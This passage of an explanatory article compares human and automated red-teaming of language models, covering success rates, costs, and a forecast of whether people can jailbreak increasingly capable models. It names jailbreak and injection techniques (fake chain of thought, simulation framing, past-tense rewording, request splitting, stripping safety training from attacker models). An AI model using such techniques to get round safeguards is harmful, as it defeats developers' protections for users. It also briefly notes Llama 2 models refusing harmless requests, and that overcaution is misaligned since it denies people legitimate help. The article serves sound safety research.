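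Prizes influence where human red teamers spend their effort, whereas an automated attacker spends its whole budget wherever the developer directs it. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, the $200 prizes for the shortest attacks gave successful competitors a reason to keep shortening their attacks instead of moving on to harder challenges, while those with no hope of a prize had little reason to continue.

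The table sets the three comparisons side by side.

| | Mulla and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker | Users' own programs | Search with an untrained model | GPT-Red, trained by self-play |
| How people count | Each user on each challenge | All together, or one at a time | Unclear, probably an average over attacks |
| Limit on attempts | None set by the study | 800 per scenario for the search, none stated for people | A limited number of trials for GPT-Red, none stated for people |
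| People's success | 47.6% | 100% together, 75% for the best individual | 13% |
| Automated success | 69.5% | 69% | 84% |

None of these studies tests a trained attacker against a group of experts with the same scenarios, feedback and budget.

OpenAI cautions that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, because people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. People were also using its best-known discovery, the "fake chain of thought", months before OpenAI announced GPT-Red. This method, which imitates the target's private reasoning, appeared in 13,878 of the attempts in the competition, which OpenAI dates to the last quarter of 2025. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, and this one had the highest success rate, at 4.3%.

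### Cost and speed

Gray Swan's competition paid $40,000 in prizes for 8,648 successful attacks, or about $4.60 each, which gives a rough idea of what human attacks cost. At about 15 cents in prizes per attempt, a success against Gemini 2.5 Pro would cost less than $2, while one against Claude Opus 4.5 would cost about $29 because it takes many more attempts. Professional testers would cost far more, and these figures leave out the organisers' work, the cost of running the models, and the time of everyone who won nothing.

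OpenAI doesn't publish a cost per attack for GPT-Red. The closest figure for an automated attack is Google DeepMind's estimate that a highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 Flash costs less than $10 to find. That estimate isn't directly comparable with the $4.60, because the injection had to work across many conversations, while a competitor's attack had to work only once.

A trained attacker also has a large fixed cost. If training costs F, each of its attacks costs c and each human attack costs h, the trained attacker becomes cheaper after

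F / (h − c)

attacks. For illustration, suppose F is $10 million, c is $1 and h is $30. The developer would break even after about 345,000 attacks. That is more than anyone needs to measure a model's weaknesses, but not out of reach for a company that trains a new model on fresh attacks every few months. A prompted attacker has almost no fixed cost, which makes it a better choice for a small team that only wants to test a product.

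Mulla and colleagues found that the median successful solution on Crucible took 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. They describe the manual solutions as 5.2 times faster, but these medians give a ratio of nearly eight. They point out that somebody who can solve a challenge in a few minutes has no reason to write a program, so the automated solutions come disproportionately from harder challenges.

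For training data, the number of successful attacks matters more than the time to the first one. Gray Swan collected 8,648 successful attacks from 464 people in three weeks. PISmith, a reinforcement-learning attacker, produced 7,132 in 250 training steps, though against a much weaker model and with a lot of repetition. Human attackers also repeat themselves. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks by a single user, which presented the situation as a simulation with a control panel. Those attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so the repetition reflected a widespread weakness.

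### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Human testers may also become less effective as the targets become more capable. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) studied this question using language models as attackers. It tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench. The attackers used four methods that imitate human jailbreaking, including PAIR and TAP, and had up to 25 attempts per request. The researchers first fine-tuned 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their safety training, so that they would not refuse to act as attackers.

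The researchers measured general ability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Averaged over all targets, attack success rose roughly linearly with the attacker's score. More capable targets were harder to break, and success fell quickly once the target's score passed the attacker's.

To describe this for a given pair, Panfilov and colleagues convert each score p into its logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's, so it is positive when the attacker scores higher. The typical relationship between the gap and the ASR was

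log( ASR / (1 − ASR) ) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

When the two scores are equal, the formula predicts a success rate of 31%. The researchers then assigned a human red teamer a score of 89.8% and applied the formula. The table lists the human's predicted success rates against targets of different ability.

| Target's score | Gap | Predicted human success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.79 | 64% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
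| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 98% | −1.72 | 2% |

If this is right, unaided people will find it steadily harder to jailbreak new models, while each new open model will give attackers a stronger tool against systems already in use. Developers would then have to retest those systems when a much better open model appears, even if the systems hadn't changed.

However, no people took part in the experiment, and the best attacker in the study scored about 62%, well below 89.8%. The forecast also depends on scores near the top of the scale, where a few mislabelled questions can change the gap considerably. A rise from 95% to 98% lowers the predicted success rate from 11% to 2%, but errors in the test could account for part of such a rise.

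General knowledge is also an imperfect measure of attacking skill. GPT-Red attacks better than GPT-5.5, the model it started from, although the two probably have similar general ability. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their method might not capture this kind of improvement, but they note that existing trained attackers often did poorly against newer targets. Test scores are an imperfect measure for people too, since two competitors with equal scores may differ greatly in experience.

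The attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in social sciences such as psychology than with their scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge for these attacks. But capable models do well at nearly everything, so it is hard to tell which ability is responsible.

Data from human attackers give the forecast only limited support. Dziemian and colleagues compared how often attacks succeeded against the 13 models with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. More capable models tended to be harder to attack, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Larger Claude models did resist attacks better than smaller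 ones, but across all the models, attack success seemed to depend more on which company trained a model than on how capable it was.

Safety training can also move a model away from the general trend in Panfilov and colleagues' data. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted. Some of that resistance had a drawback, because the Llama 2 models were known for refusing harmless requests.

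The forecast's weakest assumption is that human ability is fixed. People learn from one attack to the next, share discoveries and use new tools. A tester who has a strong model write and revise the attacks can go beyond what they could write alone. The forecast is most convincing for a person writing jailbreaks by hand.

### The work that people still do

People chose the user's task, the place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and the harmful action to aim for in the Gray Swan scenarios before GPT-Red wrote its first attack. They also required attacks to stay hidden from the user, which earlier tests of agents had not done. An automated attacker can search thoroughly within these limits, but it has no incentive to look for attacks outside them.

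Choosing these limits requires knowledge of how people will use a product and who might want to attack it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) says the benefits of using outside testers include discovering new risks and creating new safety measurements. For instance, a doctor might notice that a plausible dosage is dangerous for one group of patients. Once the doctor describes that failure, an automated attacker can look for thousands of ways to cause it.

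Ahmad and colleagues also mention public trust, which outside testers can strengthen however good the developer's own attacker becomes.

People have contributed new methods as well as new goals. According to Panfilov and colleagues, automated attackers do not naturally find some strategies that people discovered, such as moving a request into the past tense or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. These strategies often work on many models. People, in turn, often miss the unnatural strings of characters that a program can find using a model's weights. A developer who relied only on people or only on automated attackers would predictably miss some attacks.

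Gray Swan's competition is further evidence that skilled people can find broad weaknesses. Gray Swan selected 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and tried them on the other models. They worked between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A few dozen attacks that break the most resistant model may therefore be more useful to a developer than thousands that break the weakest ones.

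People also have to check the judging. Dziemian and colleagues based the passing score of 7 out of 10 on experience with earlier competitions and did not test it on this one, and two scenarios relied entirely on a language model for judging. They also tried each attack only once during the competition. When they reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, so a single success may be partly luck. A human reviewer can ask for repeat trials.

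Developers can use a cheap model to judge attacks during the search and leave expert review until the end. In one experiment, Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker the same and changed the judge. More capable judges picked the strongest attack more reliably, but the chance that at least one of the 25 attempts worked barely changed.

Companies that build automated attackers still use human red teamers. OpenAI plans to expand GPT-Red's training alongside human and third-party red teaming, and Gray Swan intends to hold regular competitions with new scenarios and the latest models. Gray Swan gives each participating company the successful attacks on that company's models, so attacks that people invent can be used to train the next automated attacker.
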